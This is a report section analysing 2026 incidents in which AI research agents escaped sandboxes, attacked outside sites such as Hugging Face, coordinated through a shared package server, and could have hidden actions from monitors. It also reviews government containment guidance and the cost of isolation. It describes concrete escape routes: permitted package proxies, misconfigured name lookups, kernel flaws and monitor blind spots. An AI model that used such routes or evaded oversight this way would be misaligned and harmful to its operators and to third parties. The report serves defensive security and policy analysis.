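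The costs are also hard to compare. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days in the ten weeks between 20 July and 1 October, but they did not cover exactly the same work, and some workloads stopped for longer. Anthropic froze changes to environments rather than stopping all training. Neither company has said how much the delay cost. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's statement of 30 November that the September pause had a real competitive cost.

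OpenAI made the same point to argue for shared standards, since it doesn't know whether its competitors take similar precautions. Anthropic also delayed pretraining for new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But according to TechCrunch, Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any security incidents, so the six weeks shouldn't be counted as time lost to the rebuild.

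### Which claims outsiders have checked

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings about the July intrusion and help identify improvements. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered how the agents behaved that month. Neither the advisers' work nor the investigation tested the environment that OpenAI opened on 1 October.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a separate pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions.

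The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their findings may not apply to the current system. The findings are still a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its monitors would notice an agent reaching the internet, because OpenAI had apparently not found these flaws itself. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

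The public also knows only part of what the reviewers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the reviewers agreed to publish a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Some results of OpenAI's attacks on its own boundary are easier to confirm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool, and that the tool has since been updated and the flaw publicly recorded. Outsiders can also inspect OpenAI's fixes to other open-source software. The public record and the fixes confirm that the agents found real weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell from them whether OpenAI has closed every route in its own clusters.

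Anthropic's own statements appear to be the only evidence for its internal changes. The review it planned with METR concerned the summer's incidents in outside test environments. To check the rebuild, a reviewer would have to try to send traffic out of Anthropic's clusters and see whether the default block stops it.

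## Government guidance on securing AI training and testing

OpenAI and Anthropic had no official standard to follow when they rebuilt their research environments. Governments and standards bodies had published a good deal about AI security before the summer of 2026, but a developer could not have used it to decide whether a particular sandbox was good enough. In October and November, the US, British and Australian governments issued advice that comes closer to making that possible.

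### What earlier frameworks covered

RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for AI developers in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* points out that these levels concern the theft of a model's weights and do not measure whether a sandbox can contain an agent. Tight limits on outbound traffic help with both problems, but a developer could guard its weights perfectly while an agent attacks someone else's website from a test machine. In the Irregular cases, the weights presumably never left the developers' servers.

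Operators can use general frameworks and catalogues of attacks to learn what to look for, but these are too broad to define how secure a sandbox must be. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers how an organisation governs risk. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI systems. Security specialists also keep catalogues of attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS.

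Guidance on AI testing often left sandbox configuration to other documents or to the teams running the tests. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluations that referred readers elsewhere for sandbox configuration, including to a document by METR. AISI's guidance of August 2025 covered sandboxes but let each team decide how far to open the network.

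Plans for handling incidents also had gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. For much smaller events, such as a model breaking into one company's website, the usual guide is NIST's SP 800-61, on responding to security incidents. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute considers frameworks of this kind inadequate for AI because responders can't observe why a system acted or control its abnormal behaviour.

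NIST held a workshop on the problem on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants discussed why isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services. Raunak and Cihon (2026), both from NIST, were still proposing ways to define an AI incident there. That same week, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on the company's package server.

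### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices and covers both training and testing. It uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean AI in general. ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

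The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only safeguards, explicit or implicit, that set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

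This definition applies whether or not a model broke through a working boundary. The July intrusion at Hugging Face counts, and so do the attacks from Irregular's open network, because the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration as an example. AISI's incident probably counts too. AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, but pressing a software maintainer to accept malicious code clearly went beyond the implied scope of the test.

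The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example with hidden instructions in a file. An Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with instructions to send out credentials, and the agent followed them. Because the agent was following instructions, a real attack of that kind would not be a control incident. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy but can be hard to apply at first. Alibaba's ROME agent may have started mining cryptocurrency on its own, or it may have installed a package with a hidden miner. Only the first would clearly qualify as a control incident, but the firewall alerts would have looked the same in both cases.

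### What the ten practices ask for

The first practice covers most of the requirements for the sandbox. Agents should have access only to the information, systems and tools they need for their task. Operators should limit network access with a strict allowlist where possible and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also use single-use infrastructure where possible and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. DeepSeek's reused containers and the server on which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages would fall short of the last two recommendations.

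NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to find and restrict the places where an agent could leave something that remains after its run ends. They single out ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

None of the ten controls under this practice specifies a type of isolation, so an operator could run every agent in a plain container and still claim to follow the list. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations. This is a good argument against plain containers, but the agencies don't state that conclusion.

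The network rule leaves a similar gap. An allowlist containing only a package server would satisfy the wording even if that server had its own internet connection, which is roughly how OpenAI's July test was set up. The agencies' advice to restrict unauthorised communication across internal systems might have prompted someone to examine the server, but only if they already saw it as a way out. Others now want stricter rules. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and specialists who spoke to Alspach (2026) for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* said the models most capable of hacking may need physically separate test environments.

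The agencies say operators should have both people and AI systems attack their controls before putting them into use. They allow AI attackers only where an action outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems. Running such tests on separate copies of the infrastructure, as OpenAI did in its September exercise, is one way to reduce that danger.

The second practice concerns the organisation and includes drills, a way for outsiders to report an incident, and independent audits of the controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run or test and start only if its leaders accept the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, so a developer that starts thousands a day can still follow the rule. But leaders who want a model released on time may accept the risk too easily,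 as the reported reaction of OpenAI's executives to their employees' warning suggests.

Practices three and four ask operators to monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. Operators should also attack their own monitors and assume that a model's output may contain an exploit aimed at them. The two practices on response ask operators to stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and keep the evidence, including the model's weights and rejected tool requests. Operators should also cancel any credentials the agents obtained and look for hidden ways back in.

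The seventh practice covers the restart. National Law Review lists the steps:

- Rebuild the affected systems from verified copies and patch or report the flaws that the agent exploited.
- Check that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
- Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
- Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

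If the incident happened in training, the recovery must not reward the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to hide that behaviour. Anthropic faced the same problem when it built live blocking for its reinforcement learning environments.

A replay tests only whether one known route is closed. OpenAI's rebuilt package server would probably have passed that test before the restart on 7 July, so operators also need to try new attacks on the rebuilt system to find other routes.

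The last three practices concern notice to affected parties, the government and the public, in addition to any legal duty to report.

In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the document addresses only the organisations that run the agents, and that its list of things to monitor omits accounts, access tokens and API keys, which an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The records of those systems are valuable evidence because the agent does not write them.

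The first complaint is partly about scope, since the document covers training and testing and does ask developers to notify victims. The second is stronger because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with working credentials, and a monitor that tracks credential use might notice such an intrusion when the network traffic looks ordinary.

### British and Australian advice

AISI published its sandboxing guidance 14 months before the US document. National Law Review overlooks that guidance when it calls the US document the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of AI agents. AISI also published proposed practices for AI developers on 12 October, four days before the US document.

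Besides changing its own tests, AISI offers other organisations an engineering playbook that includes a reference design for a testing platform, with links to open-source code where it exists. Working code can be more useful to a small testing body than a list of principles, but an organisation that copies the design may still configure it incorrectly.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given interim advice to organisations that use agents, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It recommends always running an agent in a "robust sandbox" that controls what the agent can communicate with, locally and over a network. Operators must be able to halt the agent immediately, and should make it easy for others to see where its activity comes from. Showing the source would have helped the people whom Mythos 5 approached under invented identities, though a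 model that hides its identity can get around a label it controls.

Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), followed with *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The guidance concentrates on tests of AI's hacking ability and its use in cyber defence, especially tests with reduced safeguards or with access to tools, credentials or networks. It is therefore relevant to ordinary companies and public bodies as well as AI developers. ASD wants testers to issue short-lived credentials, practise emergency shutdowns and work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access.

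ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's experiments with Mythos 5 support this warning. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to state a task's limits in the agent's instructions, which is compatible with ASD's warning as long as the instructions are an extra layer of protection.

ASD's guidance covers the whole "testing harness", which it defines to include the monitoring and supporting infrastructure used to constrain an agent. That arguably includes package servers and name-lookup services, so a tester who follows the definition has reason to examine these services, which someone thinking only about the container might overlook.

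The table's British column combines the NCSC's interim advice with the rules AISI set for its own tests. The Australian column covers ASD's key actions and stated scope.

| | US: NIST, NSA and CISA | UK: AISI and the NCSC | Australia: ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | NCSC: organisations that use agents; AISI: its own teams | Leaders responsible for tests of AI hacking ability |
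| Isolation asked for | Least access; single-use infrastructure where possible; no kind of sandbox named | "Robust sandbox"; AISI recommends full virtual machines for high-risk tests | A controlled environment that contains the agent; limited permissions |
| Network rule | Strict allowlist where possible; monitored gateway | Control over what an agent can contact; AISI requires a specific reason to open a connection | Work out how an agent could misuse network access; be able to isolate systems |
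| Verification | Attacks on the controls before use; outside auditors; checks before restart | AISI checks the design of its tests and had support from the NCSC | Tests of emergency shutdown; lessons from earlier incidents |
| Force | Voluntary | Advice; AISI's rules bind only its own work | Guidance; a separate law is planned |

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes AISI's guidance as non-binding and its methods as unstandardised. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI also depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to models before release. It therefore has little power to require a particular sandbox at a developer's own site.

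Australia intends to go further. On 10 November, after a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, the government announced plans for a law covering frontier AI companies that operate in the country. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with significant penalties. The government has not yet published a draft or said when the law would start or which companies it would cover, so it is unclear whether ASD's advice will become part of the legal standard.

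### Whether anyone can audit it

An auditor could already check parts of the US practices. The auditor can test an allowlist by trying to contact a forbidden address from inside a sandbox, and can time a shutdown in a drill. Records show whether anyone tested the controls by attacking them before use, and who approved a restart. Many of the practices also cite specific entries in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, which companies' security staff already use.

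Other parts of the guidance leave too much to the operator. If a company says that an allowlist was not possible for a test, or that a task needed certain access, the auditor has no criterion for rejecting the claim. "Robust" in the British advice could describe a plain container or a microVM. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work, so two developers could score the same event differently and both follow the practice.

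An auditor also needs a lab's permission to inspect its systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers audits by a company's own staff, who have better access than outsiders but work for the company they are checking. The US practices recommend outside auditors but give them no right to inspect a cluster or publish what they find. Even METR and Redwood, which OpenAI gave access, could not publish their full findings.

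CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, has launched a standard for firms that sell AI testing, and independent assessors can check whether a firm meets it. CREST presents the standard as a way for firms to prove that they have the expertise and methods to test AI systems. Containing a model during a test is a different ability, and it is the one Irregular had difficulty with.

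Commercial pressure might give the voluntary practices some force. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. An insurer could require a network test before each run. NIST also plans more detailed guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will update SP 800-61, possibly with a separate part on unintended actions, and examine what AI systems should record. Better records would help an auditor establish which rules were in force during a particular run.

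### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

A project called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026, tries to supply the missing measure. TechRadar describes it in an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, a firm that sells development environments and could benefit if buyers compared sandboxes more closely. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records. Each layer gets a score for the strength of its enforcement:

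- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the program inside can ignore or get around the limit.
- **2:** software enforces the limit and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator can change it.
- **3:** the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is applied.
- **4:** the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, for example because there is no network device.

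A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely an operator can set the limit. The project has scored 26 products and supplies a program that checks the claims from inside a real sandbox. It also uses the scores to judge whether a sandbox addresses particular threats. For example, a sandbox addresses data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

Coder's chief executive tried to score the OpenAI sandbox behind the Hugging Face intrusion from public information but mostly couldn't, because OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism and had not described the resource or file limits. He gave the network a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. He based the credentials score on the credentials stolen to get into Hugging Face, which are weak evidence about OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI later reported that many runs shared a login to the package server,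 which is a better reason for a low score. The isolation score is still uncertain because OpenAI hasn't said whether each sandbox had its own virtual machine.

The scale ranks kinds of barrier and doesn't estimate how likely a particular one is to hold. He gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which is enough to count towards protection against data theft, yet the boundary failed. The kernel features that make up an ordinary container belong at level 3, although a single kernel flaw can defeat them. MicroVMs get the top score, even though OpenAI's agents later escaped from virtual machines.

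The project advises operators to combine products and take the highest score at each layer. This works only if all traffic must pass through the stronger product. If a strong firewall makes an exception for a weak package server, an agent will use the server, so the server's lower score applies.

Most of the scores for the 26 products come from documentation, and the project marks those that nobody has verified. Coder's chief executive had not yet used the checking program. He also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that its score for records does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. Even measuring that speed would not have predicted OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

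## Why hardened isolation came late

Amazon released its microVM software, Firecracker, as open source in late 2018. OpenAI made microVMs compulsory in its research container service more than seven years later, on 20 July 2026. Lack of know-how doesn't explain the gap. pncnmnp, a blogger who examined the environment in which ChatGPT runs code for customers, found that it starts the gVisor sandbox. Abhishek Bhardwaj's team at OpenAI provided sandboxes for both research and products. Not every developer was as late, since Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 in microVMs before OpenAI first spoke publicly about the Hugging Face intrusion.

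The table lists eight cases in which models reached systems, people or material their operators had not meant them to reach. In one case, News Anyway reports, the security company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox built around AISI's testing framework. The model used command-line tools to get around a block on web traffic and look for answers that were freely available on GitHub, but it did not break into any outside system. The column on checking shows who tested the boundary or noticed the gap, and a dash marks missing information.

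| Case | Kind of boundary | Network rule | Who checked it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME, reported December 2025 | One sandbox per task; kernel separation unclear | Separate policy for each sandbox, enforced by a proxy | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, during training | Unclear |
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, 2026 | Simulated company networks; kernel separation unclear | Offline according to Anthropic's and OpenAI's prompts; open in fact | Neither Irregular nor Anthropic, before the runs | The connection was open |
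| OpenAI's web cache, May 2026 | Container | Web pages through a central cache | — | The cache passed on requests that changed outside sites |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test, July 2026 | Container in a virtual machine | No direct internet; package server allowed | OpenAI's responders, who repaired the server before the restart | Another flaw in the package server |
| AISI's cyber ranges, July 2026 | Full virtual machine | Open on purpose | AISI, which had accepted the risk for earlier models | The decision to grant access without a live monitor |
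| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, 2026 | Sandbox built around AISI's framework | Web traffic blocked | Frontier Security | Command-line tools got around the block |
| DeepSeek's package proxies, reported September 2026 | Containers in virtual machines; some microVMs | Separate allowlist for each task | DeepSeek's engineers, after agents had used the gap | Permitted proxies delivered code from GitHub |
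| OpenAI's training run, 20 September 2026 | Not stated; microVMs compulsory in the container service since July | Offline | OpenAI, which had attacked its own environments by August | A misconfigured name-lookup service |

### Engineering cost

Stronger isolation might have been too expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give this reason in their incident reports, so the case for this explanation depends on engineers' measurements.

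The separate kernel itself adds little startup time or memory use. If a microVM takes 0.125 seconds longer to start than a container, a million starts take an extra 125,000 seconds, or about 35 machine-hours. This is a high estimate of the difference, because 0.125 seconds is Amazon's upper limit for an entire Firecracker start. If the job keeps 10,000 sandboxes running in parallel, each slot handles 100 starts and loses 12.5 seconds over the whole job. If the program that manages each microVM uses 5 megabytes of memory, a little more than Amazon measured, 10,000 sandboxes need an extra 50 gigabytes, a small part of one large server's memory.

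A slower start-up doesn't change the result much. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, reports start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If each start takes 0.3 seconds, the total rises to about 83 machine-hours, or 30 seconds per slot. Amazon's training system created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 jobs. An extra 0.125 seconds per sandbox would have added less than one machine-hour per job.

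The sum leaves out most of a developer's costs, including the memory used inside each microVM. DeepSeek fits up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on a machine. At those densities, 10,000 sandboxes would need 13 machines with microVMs or 4 with containers, and 380,000 sandboxes would need 475 or 119. The gap should shrink when the tasks themselves use a lot of memory, because they then fill the machine under either design.

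Disk and image handling can take far longer than starting a kernel. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces slow starts to the software and data that a sandbox needs. A single saved starting state is either too large to load quickly or lacks something the agent's code will need. The paper's system prepares a set of small states that together cover most code. It cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used the same storage, and total run time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. At DeepSeek, fetching files only on demand saved one large job about 25 minutes or more. Containers have the same problem, so stronger isolation is only partly responsible for these delays. But a team that changes its sandboxes may have to rebuild the system that supplies their files.

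Averages also hide delays that matter in training. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a sandbox's overhead before the agent's first action from its overhead during each action. Start-up can dominate a short run but takes up a smaller share of a long one. An extra 0.125 seconds at start-up adds 0.4 per cent to a 30-second run and 0.02 per cent to a ten-minute run. gVisor adds work to system calls throughout the run, so its share of the total doesn't shrink in the same way as runs get longer. *LEGO-RL* reports that preparing the sandbox takes little of a run's time on average but sometimes takes much longer, and a few slow sandboxes can delay a training step that has to wait for them.

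Even very light isolation takes time when many sandboxes start together. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, which doesn't use containers, initial deployment took 35.3 per cent of the time needed to prepare an environment. Much of that time was spent creating the restricted views that separate tasks, and heavy parallel use made it slower. A fixed estimate of 0.125 seconds per start is therefore probably too low on a crowded machine, although crowding slows containers too.

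Developers can reduce the wait by preparing sandboxes in advance. When Yan and colleagues kept grading sandboxes ready at Amazon, runs got one sooner, but the system reserved more processor time. Their paired training runs didn't establish a lasting gain in speed. Start-up time may therefore have slowed training less than engineers' attention to it suggests.

Some costs depend on the hardware. Bhardwaj warned that a sandbox with direct access to a whole graphics processor can't share it with other sandboxes, although the written version of his talk adds that some hardware can divide a processor into separate instances. Most coding tasks don't need a graphics processor. A developer that rents virtual machines may have to run microVMs inside them, if the provider allows it, or pay for whole physical servers.

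The biggest omission is probably the work of adapting tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training and testing that at first used only gVisor. As tasks grew more complex and some needed several containers working together, more of them ran into missing Linux features and subtle errors. The team moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which runs each container in a microVM, and found it almost a direct replacement. Because some tasks can fail under one strong barrier but work under another, a developer that tried only gVisor might have concluded too early that strong isolation was incompatible with its tasks.

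Closing the network can break tasks regardless of the type of sandbox. In Amazon's check of 500 reference solutions, blocking outbound traffic changed the verdict on 11. At the same rate, 220 tasks in a collection of 10,000 would need attention. If each took an engineer one hour to repair, the work would take one person between five and six working weeks. The hour is an assumption, but the estimate suggests that people's time matters much more than the 35 machine-hours in the first calculation.

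OpenAI's experience in the summer fits this estimate. The microVMs were available quickly, but the rest of the move took much longer. Four weeks after OpenAI made them compulsory, a significant number of Astra workloads still had not moved.

Cost is therefore still a plausible reason for using plain containers in a large research cluster, but it explains little about the other cases. AISI was already paying for full virtual machines, and Irregular or Anthropic could have checked for an open connection in minutes.

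### Packages, web access and research speed

OpenAI says that usefulness influenced its network rules for research, and its products used a similar compromise. In January, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers' code in ChatGPT generally couldn't contact the internet, but that package managers could download software through OpenAI's internal proxies. A separate tool could also fetch files from selected public addresses. A package proxy was evidently OpenAI's normal way of making a closed sandbox useful, and few people would have seen it as an exception needing special approval.

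In several other cases, the operator also left a connection open to make the work possible, and the models used it for something else. DeepSeek's agents had package proxies so that they could install software, and AISI opened the internet partly so that agents could download tools. Convenience therefore explains more of the cases in the table than the price of microVMs does.

Closing a connection without adapting the tasks can cause new problems, as the missing files did at OpenAI in May. A developer that cuts access therefore has to supply replacements at the same time, which slows the change and may make staff reluctant to start it.

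By October, OpenAI could train without live internet access because it had built its offline world as a replacement. This suggests that live access was less valuable than OpenAI's earlier rules implied, but also that giving it up took a sizable project.

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) applied the phrase "at the cost of research velocity" to strict controls it was introducing after the intrusion, while it patched the flaws its agents had used. The company was not explaining why strong isolation had come late. The announcement doesn't attribute the phrase to any individual.

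On 5 August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports from the same event that many teams were setting aside all other work to improve detection and prevention. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its new standards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

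All these statements describe the drawbacks of tighter security after the intrusion. They make it plausible that OpenAI had avoided tighter security earlier because of the same drawbacks, but nobody quoted says so. The restart in early July doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly chose speed over safety either. Axios reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem before it resumed training, which suggests it misjudged the repair, although pressure to resume may have discouraged a harder test.

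### Boundaries that protected the operator

Anthropic has admitted to a gap in its threat model, its view of what could go wrong and who might cause it. It wrote in July that a test range with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This was a sensible way to protect Anthropic and its customers, but it did not protect the other companies that its models attacked.

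AISI's virtual machines had the same limitation. They held, keeping the agents away from AISI's other systems, but they didn't protect anyone outside the institute. Bhardwaj's talk also lists infrastructure and model weights as the things that research sandboxes must protect. His list doesn't include outside organisations, even though he expected models to attempt attacks.

Security specialists had long concentrated on theft. In *Security*, a talk given more than a year before the intrusion, Thiergart (2025) described theft of model weights as the danger people often discuss. She explained RAND's five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer faces, from amateurs to nation states. She helps lead an industry group that wants American developers to be able to reach the highest level. She informally estimated that most leading developers were then finishing level 2 and moving towards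 level 3, which covers cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders.

But she also warned that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat and prepare strong containment. She mentioned that someone had recently used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which all containers on a machine share. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The warning followed tests in which models had shown they could escape their environments. So at least some of the people involved knew of the danger.

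The evidence better fits a slower process, in which operators decided what was safe when models were weak and kept the same arrangement as the models improved. AISI describes its own decision to allow internet access this way, and says its settings are common practice in the field. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. Its July 2026 review covered 141,006 runs that might have had internet access, with far more capable models. By then, an open connection that would probably have been harmless in the first tests had become dangerous.

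Anthropic had partly updated its threat model. Since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, it has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and by April its security team was planning for threats beyond theft. But Anthropic applied this broader threat model to its own clusters before it applied it to the outside tests, in which it deliberately removed its models' filters.

This explanation is weaker for OpenAI's July test because OpenAI had planned for uncontrolled outbound traffic. It seems to have underestimated how well agents could attack a permitted service and how much they could achieve by sharing what they found.

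### Alerts, vetting and divided responsibility

Alderson, a software blogger, attributes the failures to a difference in culture. In his view, people who work on AI safety get used to measures that make bad behaviour less likely, while security engineers consider a known hole closed only if the fix works every time. His example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On a benchmark that an Anthropic employee had cited as a sign of success, attacks succeeded against the best model within 15 attempts in 2 per cent of cases.

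Alderson estimates that an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the average is nearer 740, and 500 attempts give about an even chance of success. His argument still holds, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and at that scale an attack that works once in 740 attempts will succeed many times.

This contrast is too simple to describe whole companies, though. Bhardwaj had put security before performance in his July talk, and Anthropic had let security work override research in April. Both companies employed people who thought the way Alderson recommends, but the companies didn't apply that thinking to every system that mattered.

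OpenAI's plans after the intrusion suggest why. According to its technical report, unexpected behaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and a response can require several specialist teams. OpenAI promised to specify which teams must take part and to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. This authority was probably unclear in June, since a company has little need to clarify what everyone already knows, but OpenAI hasn't said who could have stopped the hacking test on 27 June. Two groups of staff had also noticed the message board before the leaders responsible for incident response knew of it, which supports the same inference.

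Alderson also thinks both companies were struggling with false alarms. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's human reviewers dismissing correct warnings about RL environments, but those warnings were about cheating and broken tasks, not a model leaving its sandbox.

False alarms explain even less about why OpenAI's responders let the test continue in June. They already understood what the agents were doing, so better detection would have changed nothing at that point.

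Anthropic's account shows more clearly that the company outgrew its checks. Its monitoring of training environments had expanded from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after this monitoring found signs of cheating. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to judge every warning. It also traced some faults to messy code that had built up.

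These were mainly problems with tasks and rewards, but they probably affected isolation too. An environment often comes with its own software and sometimes its own network settings, so each new one adds another boundary to check. A team that can't keep up with broken tasks is unlikely to test every boundary by hand. Amazon's falsely labelled "egress-denied" sandboxes show how easily an open boundary can go unnoticed. Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole was also growing too quickly for a security team of fixed capacity to protect.

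### Competition between developers

The most direct evidence that deadlines affected security comes from the *New York Times*, which reported that OpenAI executives answered a warning about monitoring by saying that tests had to go ahead for models to come out on time. Thiergart gave more general evidence in 2025, arguing that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would be prohibitively expensive for AI developers, who have to keep a competitive pace. She called for better methods that suit the industry. Even as an advocate of the strictest protection, she accepted that security had to let developers keep that pace.

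Outside testers feel the pressure too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A testing firm in that position would find it hard to ask for another week to attack its own sandbox before starting the tests.

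Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a customer wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Canal objected that he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with hostile governments. He said one leading developer dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could use the open internet to find new ones. This is one person's account of an unnamed company, but if it is accurate, at least one developer saw the internet as free test material and gave little thought to whose systems its model might attack.

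Competition can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict who had weak boundaries. AISI has no product to sell and still left its network open. Moonshot competes with much larger companies and used tens of millions of microVMs. Pressure to release a model leaves less time for checking, but it can also favour strong isolation when a developer builds it in from the start and doesn't have to stop work to add it later.

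### Whether stronger sandboxes would have helped

If every sandbox in the table had run in a perfect microVM, only ROME might have turned out differently, and the published account doesn't establish how it opened its tunnel. OpenAI's agents would still have reached the internet through the package server and the web cache, because a microVM would have allowed both connections. Irregular's open network would have remained open. AISI's agents already ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out of them. The Stack noted soon after the July intrusion that, going by OpenAI's disclosures, the sandbox design hadn't been the problem.

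The objection is correct about the separate kernel, so the cost of microVMs matters less to these incidents than why operators left networks and shared services open. On the available evidence, they did so mostly for convenience and because they had an outdated view of what models could do.

But hardened isolation also blocks outbound traffic at a second layer and excludes shared services that agents can write to, and these requirements would have helped in more cases. A second default block would have kept Irregular's network closed even after the first setting went wrong. Without a shared writable server, OpenAI's agents could not have used one as a message board. But a block around the sandboxes isn't enough if the operator exempts the package server, so OpenAI would also have had to cut off that server's internet access to stop the July intrusion.

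Separate kernels still matter once another protection has failed. On 19 July, a kernel flaw let agents escape the package server's container into OpenAI's wider environment. If the server had run in its own microVM, the same flaw would have given them control of only the microVM's kernel, and they would have needed another flaw to reach the host. Models also tend to take the easiest way out, so as operators close open connections and package servers, more agents will try to break out of the sandbox itself. In OpenAI's autumn exercise, some agents escaped from virtual machines.

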